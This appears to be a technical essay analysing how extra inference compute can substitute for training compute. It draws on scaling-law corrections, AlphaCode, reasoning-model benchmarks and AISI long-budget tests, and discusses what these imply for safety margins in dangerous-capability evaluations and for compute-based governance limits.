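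Epoch AI later reproduced the survey's estimates of the longest span for each technique. Dividing the training span by the inference span gives an average rate:

| Technique | Adds | Training span | Inference span | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | Training | 1.2 OOM | 0.7 OOM | 1.7 |
| Pruning | Training | about 1 OOM | about 1 OOM | about 1 |
| Tree search | Inference | 1.6 OOM | 1.6 OOM | 1 |
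| Repeated sampling, answers costly to check | Inference | 1 OOM | 1.45 OOM | 0.7 |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | Inference | 3 OOM | 6 OOM | 0.5 |
| Chain of thought | Inference | no estimate | no estimate | – |

Only some of these rows apply to a misuser. The developer decides how much to overtrain or prune a model before release, and nobody can reverse that decision by using more compute to run the model. A misuser with a finished model can run more searches, draw more samples or let the model reason for longer. For these techniques, the average rates lie between 0.5 and 1, the same range as Ord's rule of thumb.

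### Chinchilla: paying for a smaller model

The survey's example of overtraining starts from Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Its designers concluded that training on about 20 tokens per weight gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. According to Villalobos and Atkinson, a developer could match Chinchilla with a model that needs one order of magnitude less compute for inference but two orders of magnitude more for training.

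This example depends on a formula that predicts loss *L* from the number of weights *N* and training tokens *D*. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla scaling*, later found that the original version fitted DeepMind's data poorly, and they listed the survey among the works that had relied on it. Their corrected version is

$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

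The constant is loss that no amount of training can remove. The next term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the last is the loss due to limited data. For Chinchilla, these two terms come to about 0.081 and 0.075, or 0.157 together. A smaller model has a larger size term, so it needs enough extra text to reduce the data term by the same amount. Solving the formula for several sizes gives these combinations, all with Chinchilla's loss:

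| Weights | Training tokens | Training compute relative to Chinchilla | Inference compute per token relative to Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 1.3 | 1/2 |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 5.2 | 1/4 |
| 14 billion | 137 trillion | 20 | 1/5 |
| 11.7 billion | 2,700 trillion | 325 | 1/6 |

Halving Chinchilla's size raises training compute by only 30%, but going from a fifth of its size to a sixth multiplies training compute by 16. One arm of the L comes from a limit at about 10.7 billion weights, where the size term alone reaches 0.157 and no amount of text can make up for it. The other arm appears when a developer tries to save training compute by using a model larger than Chinchilla. A larger model needs less text but uses more compute on each token, and Chinchilla is already close to the size that minimizes total training compute.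 Making it much bigger would raise both training and inference compute.

The survey's example therefore fails under the corrected formula, because saving 1 OOM of inference would take a model with 7 billion weights, which is below the minimum size. The survey's estimated span, 1.2 OOM of extra training for 0.7 OOM of inference saved, is closer to the corrected result. The marginal rate reaches 6 to 1 at about 15 billion weights, where 1 OOM of extra training has saved about 0.66 OOM of inference. The minimum size also assumes a fixed training method and kind of text. A developer with better data could match Chinchilla with a smaller model, but that would be progress in training methods rather than a trade between training and inference compute.

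### AlphaCode: sampling instead of training

The survey uses AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming competitions, as its example of repeated sampling. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a model with 1 order of magnitude (OOM) less training compute could match AlphaCode by using 1.5 OOM more inference compute, a rate of about 0.67 OOM of training per OOM of inference.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a system that generated up to a million programs for each problem and ran them on the example tests in the problem statement, which eliminated more than 99% of them. The system then grouped the rest by how they behaved on further inputs and submitted at most ten, starting with one from the largest group. In ten real competitions, it finished slightly below the middle of the field on average.

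Without the grouping step, the largest model solved 16.9% of the validation problems with 1,000 samples each, 23.9% with 10,000, 28.2% with 100,000 and 31.8% with a million. Each tenfold increase helped, but the gain fell from 7 percentage points to 4.3 and then 3.6. The limit of ten submissions explains part of the decline, since a correct program counts only if it is among the ten submitted. When programs were selected at random instead of by the tests, extra samples made no difference.

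Better models also gained more from each tenfold increase in samples. Suppose a strong model gains 5 percentage points per OOM of samples and a weak one gains 4, both starting from zero. To solve 20% of the problems, the strong model needs 4 OOM and the weak one 5, a gap of 1 OOM. To solve 30%, they need 6 and 7.5 OOM, a gap of 1.5. The difference in training is the same in both cases, so the exchange rate has fallen by a third. A rate measured on easy targets would therefore underestimate how many extra samples the weaker model needs to match the stronger one on hard targets.

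The limited span matters even more for a compute margin. At a constant rate of 0.67, a 1,000-fold shortfall in inference budget is equivalent to 2 OOM of training, a factor of 100. But when answers are hard to check, the survey's span covers only 1.45 OOM of inference, about a 28-fold increase, which is equivalent to 1 OOM of training. Beyond that point, the rate is at most 1/6, so the remaining 1.55 OOM adds at most 0.26 OOM of training, and the total margin is at most a factor of about 18.

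### Answers that are cheap to check

The span is much longer if a misuser can recognise a correct answer at almost no cost and lose nothing by failing. The survey's examples are a program that has to pass automatic tests and a formal proof of a mathematical statement. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

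A model that succeeds once in a million attempts has a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in a million attempts, but an evaluator who makes only ten will almost certainly record a failure. For such tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that 6 OOM of extra inference could replace 3 OOM of training. This rate of 0.5 is the lowest in the table, but it holds over so many orders of magnitude that the resulting margin is the largest. If the evaluator's inference compute falls short by a factor of 1,000, the margin is 1.5 OOM of training compute, a factor of 32. If it falls short by a factor of a million, the margin is a factor of 1,000.

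A millionfold increase in inference compute is less extreme than it sounds, because by the survey's figures for GPT-3, generating one token with a million times the usual compute would still take only a millionth of the compute used to train the model.

Later work supports part of this estimate. Brown (2025), in an Oxford master's thesis, found that the share of problems solved by at least one sample often grows steadily with the logarithm of the number of samples over 4 OOM. With repeated sampling and automatic checking, the small model Llama-8B outperformed a single attempt by GPT-4o, a far stronger model, on every task studied. This confirms that the span is long for tasks that can be checked automatically, though comparing two models from different developers doesn't give a rate per OOM of training.

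Villalobos and Atkinson thought that few economically important tasks would qualify, since solutions are usually easy to check only when the task has a concrete goal in a formal system. They named hacking as a possible exception, which is a reason for evaluators not to dismiss the long span as limited to mathematics and programming. The check also has to be reliable. If a test wrongly accepts one bad program in 10,000, and the model writes a good one only once in a million attempts, about 99 of every 100 programs that pass will be bad. More sampling doesn't change that proportion.

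### Why the savings do not add up

If two techniques each replace 1 OOM of training compute and work independently, together they replace 2 OOM. Villalobos and Atkinson confirmed that this happens in at least some cases, but considered those cases special. They expected combinations to save around 2 to 3 OOM at most, because a third technique would rarely add much. Where answers are easy to check, the combined trade might reach 6 OOM or more.

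Techniques interfere with each other when they reduce compute in the same way. Overtraining and pruning both reduce inference compute by reducing the number of weights. A model with 14 billion weights that matches Chinchilla is already close to the minimum of 10.7 billion needed to match it. If the same minimum applied to pruned networks, pruning could remove only about a quarter of the weights before performance fell, far short of the survey's estimate of a tenfold reduction from pruning alone. Overtraining and tree search combine better, since a smaller network uses less compute for each step of the search without changing what the search can find.

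Overtraining also combines well with repeated sampling. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) found this in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, using 106 small models of 5 to 901 million weights. They extended the Chinchilla formula with a term for the number of samples and looked for the best model under fixed training and inference budgets. The best model was consistently smaller, and trained on far more text, than the Chinchilla rule recommends. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the best overtrained model had 37 million weights and succeeded 49.9% of the time, while the best model trained according to the Chinchilla rule had 455 million weights and succeeded 27.3% of the time. Both had the same training compute and inference budget, but the inference budget allowed about 27 samples from the small model and only two from the large one.

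The result held on all eight tasks and, where the researchers tested it, after fine-tuning. However, they counted a question as solved if any sample was correct, which assumes a perfect way to check answers, and every model was tiny by current standards. For evaluators, the result means that two models with equal training compute can gain very different amounts from the same sampling budget. The smaller model may look weaker in a single attempt but be more capable for someone who can run thousands of attempts.

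In discussing governance, Epoch AI concluded that extra inference compute might improve a model's performance as much as 100 times more training compute would, roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. On some tasks, people could then use an existing model to simulate one larger than any yet built. An evaluator could therefore partly assess a better-trained model before it exists by spending heavily on inference for a few tasks. The results would cover only those tasks, and the evaluator's budget would limit how much improvement could be simulated.

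### What has dated

Some of the survey's estimates extrapolate well beyond the data. For pruning, the survey projected that the inference span would grow by 0.08 OOM per OOM of training compute. For sampling with cheap checks, it projected that both spans would grow by 0.75 OOM per OOM of training compute, so a model with 100 times more training compute than those in the original data would have an inference span of 7.5 OOM instead of 6. The survey cautions that its estimates extrapolate over many orders of magnitude and that readers should be sceptical. The figures for tree search come from board games, where the span shrinks suddenly to zero as play approaches perfection.

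Villalobos and Atkinson thought that GPT-4 and PaLM 2, the most recent language models they considered, probably used little inference compute relative to their training, because a company that serves millions of users saves money by using less compute per answer. Someone misusing such a model would still have most of the span available. Reasoning models already use part of the span because they write long chains of thought by default, and an ordinary test of one includes that benefit. Adding the full span as a margin would count that part twice.

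Later summaries also left out some of the survey's qualifications. To estimate how companies should divide their spending, Epoch AI dropped the words "somewhat more than" and treated 1 OOM of training as equal to 1 OOM of inference. This simplification has little effect on that estimate because the best division changes slowly with the rate, but it matters more for a safety margin. Over the 1.45 OOM span for costly checks, a rate of 1 gives a factor of 28, nearly three times the survey's factor of ten.

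The survey gives no exchange rate for chain of thought. In 2023, users could ask a model to reason step by step but had little control over how long it reasoned, so there was no curve of performance against reasoning length to measure. Reasoning models later made the length adjustable.

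## Reasoning models: the rate on science and mathematics questions

A language model does a nearly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can apply more computation to a hard question only by writing more tokens. It reads the steps it has already written as it produces the next one, so it can break a long calculation into easy steps, check a result, or abandon an approach that has failed.

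Models made poor use of long chains of thought until developers trained them with reinforcement learning. The model writes many chains of thought, and training makes the ones that end in a correct answer more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the first of these reasoning models, and described how it learned to correct its mistakes, split difficult steps into simpler ones and change its approach when the current one wasn't working. Longer reasoning now brings clear gains. In *Exstill*, Wei et al. (2026) report that raising the effort setting of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 increases its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and uses about 2.5 times as many tokens.

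Ord's rate of 2 for reinforcement learning comes mainly from the best-known chart in OpenAI's announcement. The chart plots o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. Accuracy rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, and the slope is about twice as steep for inference as for reinforcement learning. The chart gives no rate for training as a whole because it doesn't vary pre-training. Epoch AI also points out that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes. The slope for reinforcement learning depends on the algorithm, and in one small-scale comparison a newer algorithm had more than twice the slope of an older one.

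The gains also depend heavily on the subject. When OpenAI compared o1 with its ordinary model GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in the natural sciences, the score rose from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics but only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's AIME score from 74.4% to 83.3%, but its GPQA Diamond score only from 77.3% to 78.0%. *MMR-Life* (2026), which tests reasoning about sets of images, found that accuracy across 14 models rose roughly with the logarithm of response length, but that more reasoning did not help with inductive questions, where a model must infer a general rule from examples.

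### How difficulty changes the rate

A month before o1 appeared, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared extra inference directly with a larger model. The study used a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark and sorted the problems into five groups by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts.

The researchers used extra inference in two ways. They fine-tuned one model to revise its own earlier answers and trained a verifier, a second model that scores each step of a solution, to guide a search. For each group of problems, they chose the settings that worked best. This matched the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute.

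They then compared this small model with one that had about 14 times as many weights, trained on the same amount of text, which gave a single answer. Both options had the same total compute for training and inference together. Since the larger model costs *M* = 14 times more both to train and to run, the small model can use more inference by a factor of

$$k = M + \frac{3(M-1)}{R}$$

where *R* is the number of tokens the developer expects to generate with the model, divided by the number of tokens in its training data. The 3 appears because training takes three times as much compute per token as inference. Snell and colleagues tested three values of *R*. They did not calculate exchange rates, but the larger model had 14 times the training compute, or 1.15 OOM, so a tie between the two models would imply a token rate of 1.15/log₁₀ *k*:

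| *R* | Extra inference for the small model | Token rate if the models tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times | 0.48 |
| 0.79 | 63 times | 0.64 |
| 22 | 16 times | 0.96 |

The true rate is higher than the one in the table if the small model wins, and lower if it loses. On easy questions, the small model with revisions won with only 16 times the inference, so the rate was above 0.96. On harder questions, it lost at that budget but could still win with a larger one. On the hardest group, extra inference helped very little at any budget, so the rate was close to zero. Snell and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of compute are "not 1-to-1 exchangeable".

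The value of *R* matters to a developer dividing a budget between training and inference. A misuser starts with a finished model and pays only for inference, so what matters is whether any affordable amount of inference lets the model catch up. These experiments suggest that it doesn't for problems the model almost never solves.

More inference compute sometimes reduced accuracy. On easy problems, one form of search became less accurate as its budget grew, probably because it found solutions that the verifier overrated. The revision model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones by continuing to revise, so the researchers had to select the best answer from the whole sequence of revisions.

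Later work found that inference compute could close much larger gaps in model size. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with one billion weights outperformed one with 405 billion on 500 MATH problems. The one-billion figure excludes a separate verifier that helped choose among the model's answers. The best method again depended on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) likewise found that no single method worked best across eight open models. If evaluators measure an exchange rate with a poor method, it will be too low for a misuser who knows a better one.

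### Seventy percent on GPQA Diamond

The most direct estimate for reasoning models comes from Ruiloba Portilla, who analysed published test results in August 2026 as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's governance team has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. This limit would be weak if users could compensate for less training with more inference. In an essay for Forethought, Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that, with 10,000 times as much inference, performs like one trained with 10²⁷.

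To test this, Ruiloba Portilla proceeded as follows:

1. Collect test runs from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, each with a score and the total number of tokens the model wrote, and match them with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute.
2. Sort the models into bands of training compute, each half an OOM wide, and sort the runs into eight bands by tokens.
3. Average the ten best scores in each combination of bands, and join these averages into one curve for each level of training compute.
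4. Read off how many tokens each curve needs to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond.

Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens for the whole benchmark, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. The post describes this difference as 1.4 OOM, but the token counts give a smaller figure:

$$\log_{10}\frac{1{,}600{,}000}{111{,}300} = \log_{10} 14.4 = 1.16$$

One OOM of training was therefore worth 1.16 OOM of inference, which makes the exchange rate 0.86 (1/1.16) instead of the 0.71 that follows from the published figure. Both rates lie within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson gave in 2023, so the post's claim to agree with their survey still holds. However, the choice of rate considerably affects a safety margin. A 1,000-fold shortfall in the inference budget would equal 390 times more training compute at the corrected rate and 139 times more at the published one.

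Neither rate is likely to hold over 3 OOM, because scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens in every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined. Models with more training compute also reached higher scores at any given token budget. On this evidence, the 3 OOM lift in Ord's example of a 10,000-fold increase looks too high for a single long chain of thought.

These rates are measured in tokens. If the number of weights grows with the square root of training compute, as under the Chinchilla rule, the smaller model takes about 3.2 times fewer FLOP per token. It uses 14.4 times as many tokens, so it needs only 4.6 times as much inference compute. That is 0.66 OOM of inference per OOM of training, or an exchange rate of 1.5. This is only an illustration, because developers now often overtrain small models, and many models use only some of their weights for each token.

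The training bands add uncertainty. Two models in bands whose lower edges are 1 OOM apart can differ by 0.5 to 1.5 OOM in training compute. With the same token counts, the token rate could then be anywhere from 0.43 to 1.3, although averages over ten runs are unlikely to fall at the extremes.

### What the bands mix together

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. If each run covered them once, the smaller models wrote about 8,100 tokens per question, which is typical of a reasoning model. The larger ones wrote about 560, roughly a page of working, which an ordinary model might write. The comparison is therefore probably between small models with reasoning training and large models without it. If so, part of the gap attributed to tokens would come from the difference in training methods.

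Release dates cause a similar problem. Ruiloba Portilla notes that newer models tend to score higher and can make use of more tokens. If the runs with the most tokens come mainly from newer models, better training makes long reasoning look more effective than it is, and the true rate is lower than 0.86.

Two models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, show how large this effect can be. V4-Flash, the smaller model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), scores 71.2% on GPQA Diamond with its reasoning mode off, so it passes 70% without the long reasoning that other models of its class needed. Its pre-training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, based on figures in LabIndex's *DeepSeek V4*. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that, a few months later, the base model of V4.1-Flash roughly matched that of the larger V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding. It used a quarter as many weights per token but trained on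 45 trillion tokens instead of 33 trillion, so it needed about a third of the training compute.

The number of tokens needed to reach a given score can also fall quickly. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, Epoch AI found that o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. This ninefold difference over eight months is not far below the 14.4-fold one on GPQA Diamond. However, GPT-5.2 may also have had more training compute.

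Averaging the ten best runs in each band creates another bias. If one band contains 200 runs and another contains 12, the top ten will score higher in the first even if the models in both bands are equally good on average. The direction of this error depends on which models Artificial Analysis tested.

A model's token count may also overstate how many tokens it needed. *When2Think* (2026) found that the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo-3 wrote more than the 32-billion-weight version and still scored lower. In *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical tests, OpenAI's open models wrote more on questions they got wrong, probably because those questions were harder. If a model that writes 8,000 tokens by default could have reached the same score with 4,000, the equal-performance curve based on its default count is in the wrong place.

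Finally, the analysis leaves out repeated sampling. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns that one long chain of thought, many separate attempts and a search over partial answers behave differently, so treating them as one budget makes results hard to compare. Performance can level off as a chain of thought gets longer while further attempts still help. OpenAI tested a version of o1 on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It would have averaged 156 points with 50 randomly chosen submissions per problem, but scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, with 10,000. A misuser with a reliable way to check answers could therefore go well beyond the plateaus in Ruiloba Portilla's data.

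### Comparing models from the same developer

Comparing models from one developer avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pre-training compute an ordinary model would have needed to match its reasoning successor. On GPQA Diamond, it estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much to match o1. Because Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, the paper could also separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer reasoning for that model.

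The total gain over the previous model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was about tenfold, and reasoning training and longer reasoning contributed roughly equally. Longer reasoning was therefore worth about a threefold increase in pre-training compute, or 0.5 OOM. It took 10 to 20 times as many tokens, or 1 to 1.3 OOM, so the exchange rate was about 0.4 to 0.5. Because the same model ran in both modes, release dates and training methods can't explain the difference between them. The estimate is still rough, because it assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, and because the individual estimates of the total gain ranged from 1 to 100.

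Ruiloba Portilla also compared two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Epoch AI estimates that the larger one took nine times as much training compute. It uses only 1.4 times as many weights per token, rather than the three times that the square-root rule would predict, so its rates in tokens and in FLOP would be similar.

The larger model scored higher on every benchmark, but it did not always benefit more from longer reasoning. On SciCode, a set of programming problems from scientific research, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much from longer reasoning as the smaller one. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, a test of handling customer-service requests with tools. The post calls these gains per token, but they are gains per tenfold increase in tokens.

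If the slopes on SciCode stayed constant, the smaller model would need more than 5 OOM of extra inference to gain as much as the larger one gains from 1 OOM. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that inference substitutes for training most effectively on harder and longer tasks. The SciCode result suggests the opposite when extra inference is used to bring a small model up to a large one's performance, and agrees better with Snell and colleagues' results on their hardest problems. Evaluators therefore also shouldn't use a small model's gain from extra inference to estimate a large model's, because the large model may gain much more on hard tasks.

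Each slope comes from only two runs, one at low and one at high reasoning effort, so an error of a few percentage points in either score could change it substantially. The ratio is especially unstable when the smaller model barely improves, because the divisor is then close to zero.

The measurement would be more reliable if researchers trained both models themselves and changed only one thing. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind from October 2026, though it adds computation to every token instead of adding tokens. The researchers made a model with 0.8 billion weights run some of its layers more than once, and continued training it alongside an otherwise identical model without the repeated layers. After 5 billion tokens, the unmodified model needed 18% more training data to match the looped one. But the repeated layers also added 16% to the compute for each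 training token, so the net saving was less than 2%. If the loop adds the same 16% at inference, the exchange rate is only about 0.1.

DeepSeek's two V4 models allow a comparison at a much larger scale. V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights per token and V4-Flash uses 13 billion. They trained on 33 and 32 trillion tokens respectively, so V4-Pro had about 3.9 times the pre-training compute, or 0.59 OOM. *DeepSeek-V4* gives scores for both models with reasoning switched off and at two levels of effort, High and Max:

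| Benchmark | V4-Flash, Max | V4-Pro, High | V4-Pro, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 34.8% | 34.5% | 7.7% |
| Apex Shortlist (competition mathematics) | 85.7% | 85.5% | 9.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.9% |
| SimpleQA Verified (factual questions) | 34.1% | 46.2% | 45.0% |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (tasks on a computer) | 56.9% | 63.3% | 59.1% |

On Humanity's Last Exam and the mathematics problems, more reasoning lets the smaller model match the larger one almost exactly. DeepSeek allowed three times as much text at Max as at High. If the models also used three times as many tokens, a difference of 0.48 OOM, the exchange rate would be about 1.2. But an answer can end long before the limit, and DeepSeek also penalised long answers less when training the Max mode, so this figure is little more than a guess.

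On factual questions and computer tasks, V4-Flash at its highest effort scores lower than V4-Pro without reasoning. *DeepSeek-V4* attributes the gap in knowledge to V4-Pro's greater number of weights, and a fact that a model never stored is hard to recover by reasoning. There is therefore no exchange rate between the two models on these benchmarks within the range that DeepSeek tested.

The matches in the table lasted only until the end of July 2026, when DeepSeek released a new version of V4-Flash with the same architecture and fresh fine-tuning. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that the new version overtook V4-Pro on independent tests. The smaller model no longer needed extra inference to make up for its smaller pre-training run. Its effective compute had risen even though its pre-training compute had not, so an exchange rate based on pre-training FLOP alone would no longer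 describe the pair.

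## The UK AI Security Institute's large-budget tests: where more inference stops helping

The smaller models in Ruiloba Portilla's comparison wrote about 8,100 tokens for each GPQA Diamond question. An AI agent working through a computer network can use more than 10,000 times as many, and exchange rates measured on exam questions can't show whether extra tokens still help at that scale. In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues at AISI reported tests with budgets of 5 to 100 million tokens per run, large enough to see where some models stop improving.

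### How the study worked

The main experiment covered six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. It tested each on five benchmarks: FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, HealthBench, SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. The researchers added AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity tests, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks. One test is a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text using up to 50 million tokens. The other is The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, with a cap of 100 million tokens.

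All six models in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold. When a model's working text passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary written by the model. This technique, called context compaction, lets a run continue beyond the amount of text a model can take in at once. After each answer, the scaffold prompted the model to refine it or try a different approach. The run ended if another model judged at least three answers in a row to be equivalent.

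Each model had ten runs per task. In five, the scaffold confirmed only that it had saved the answer. In the other five, it reported whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned) and ended the run at the first fully correct answer.

In both cases, a task counted as solved if any submission was correct. This is generous for the runs without feedback, since a real user would not know which answer to keep. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

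The budgets count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, and an agent rereads its working text at each step. On SWE-Bench Pro, the researchers equate 250 turns with about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per turn, most of which must be rereading. At that rate, a budget of 30 million tokens covers fewer than 500 turns. The exchange rates from GPQA Diamond count only the tokens a model wrote. An evaluator can still apply them to the ratio of two total budgets if rereading makes up a similar share of both, which is roughly true once compaction keeps the working text below a fixed length.

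### Gains beyond the usual budget

McFadyen and colleagues compared each model's score at the typical budget in published evaluations with its score at their own, higher cap. The last column below shows the gain per order of magnitude (OOM) of budget increase.

| Benchmark | Typical budget and cap (tokens) | Average gain and spread across models (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
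| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread across models is almost as large as the average gain, so the average poorly predicts any one model's gain. The FrontierMath result also rests on only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is about 1.4 problems.

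The researchers conclude that scores on both software engineering benchmarks have little room to improve beyond typical budgets. This is doubtful for TerminalBench, because they raised its budget by only 37%. Extrapolated to a tenfold increase, its gain is closer to FrontierMath's than to SWE-Bench Pro's, although an estimate from such a short range is rough. The starting budget of 7.3 million tokens was also high. TerminalBench limits time instead of tokens, and that budget corresponds to its longest limit, 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes.

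AISI's blog post on this research uses a different baseline, one million tokens. It reports that raising the budget to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on the two software engineering benchmarks and by about 22% on mathematics and academic questions (the limit for Humanity's Last Exam was 5 million). These are probably relative increases. On FrontierMath, average success rose from about 51% to 62.5%, a gain of 11.7 percentage points, or 23% in relative terms. An evaluator who read the blog's figures as percentage points would overstate the FrontierMath gain by roughly a factor of two.

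Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where models gained 15.5 points with it and 8.3 without. A model can keep trying when it is told its answer is wrong, but without feedback it tends to settle on an answer. Someone misusing a model gets this feedback only on tasks where the result shows whether the attempt succeeded, such as an attack on a computer.

### The missing training side

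These gains give only *b*, the inference term in the board-game formula for the exchange rate, *r* = *b*/*a*. McFadyen and colleagues compared models by release date and did not vary training compute, so their curves do not show *a*, the gain from ten times more training compute. On FrontierMath, *b* is 11.7 points between one and ten million tokens. The exchange rate would be 0.78 if ten times more training compute added 15 points, and 0.39 if it added 30. Newer models scored higher on most of the benchmarks, but their developers had also improved their training methods, so the higher scores cannot be attributed to training compute alone.

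The AISI curves are more useful for finding where extra inference stops helping. On HealthBench, the cap was 2.8 OOM above the typical budget. At Ord's rate of 0.7, this would give a margin of about 90 times the training compute, but the extra tokens raised the score by only 0.3 points. On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's standard cap for these tasks is 2.5 million, so at least 1.3 OOM of additional inference is useful. At the same rate, that is equivalent to about 8 times the training compute. The curves don't show how much further the conversion holds.

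### When a curve counts as flat

The researchers treated a curve as having reached a plateau if it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens over the last doubling of the budget. With *y* as the score in percent, the condition is

$$\frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2} < 1$$

Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, the curve counts as flat only if the last doubling of the budget adds less than 0.3 points. With 100 tasks and five runs each, one success in the second half of the budget adds 0.2 points, which is still flat, but two add 0.4 points, which counts as rising. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs, one late success is enough for the curve to count as rising.

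| Benchmark | Models still improving at the cap |
|---|---|
| TerminalBench | All six |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | All ten |
| The Last Ones | Three of five |
| FrontierMath | Most of the later models, but not the two oldest |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Two of six with feedback, one of six without |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Mixed |
| HealthBench | None |

On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, none levelled off before the usual 64,000, so a standard test of any of these models would have stopped too early.

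The results for SWE-Bench Pro follow no clear pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 was still improving only in the runs without feedback, and Opus 4.6 only in the runs with it. This is most likely due to chance, since one or two late successes determine whether a model counts as still improving. The researchers also note that the curves for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, which formally count as rising, look as if they would flatten soon after the cap.

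### Cyber tasks and the cost of long runs

In the March 2026 study with Irregular, AISI found that models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. Going from 50 to 100 million tokens would add about as many points as going from 2 to 4 million, but would take 25 times as many additional tokens.

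The cost is still modest. At the 50 million limit, an average run cost around $10 and none cost more than $60. The $1,000 that Anthropic allowed for each attempt in 2023 would pay for about 100 average runs.

A misuser with that much money has to choose between one long run and many short ones. In AISI's illustration, 50 million tokens could instead be split into 25 attempts of 2 million each. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed with probability 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%, compared with 30% for a single long run. But the 5% is an average over tasks. If the model always solves the easiest 5% of tasks and never solves the rest, 25 short attempts would still solve only 5%.

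McFadyen and colleagues' results on splitting a budget suggest that long tasks are closer to the second case. They compared one run with ten runs that shared the same total budget. Ten runs became better at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, between 5 and 10 million on TerminalBench, and between 23 and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Longer tasks need a larger budget before splitting helps because each attempt has to be long enough to make progress.

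Irregular proposes choosing the length of an attempt by the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the budget per attempt is very small, because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult tasks. For a misuser who can retry, the budget with the lowest cost per success is the point at which to abandon an attempt and start again, and it may be well below the saturation point.

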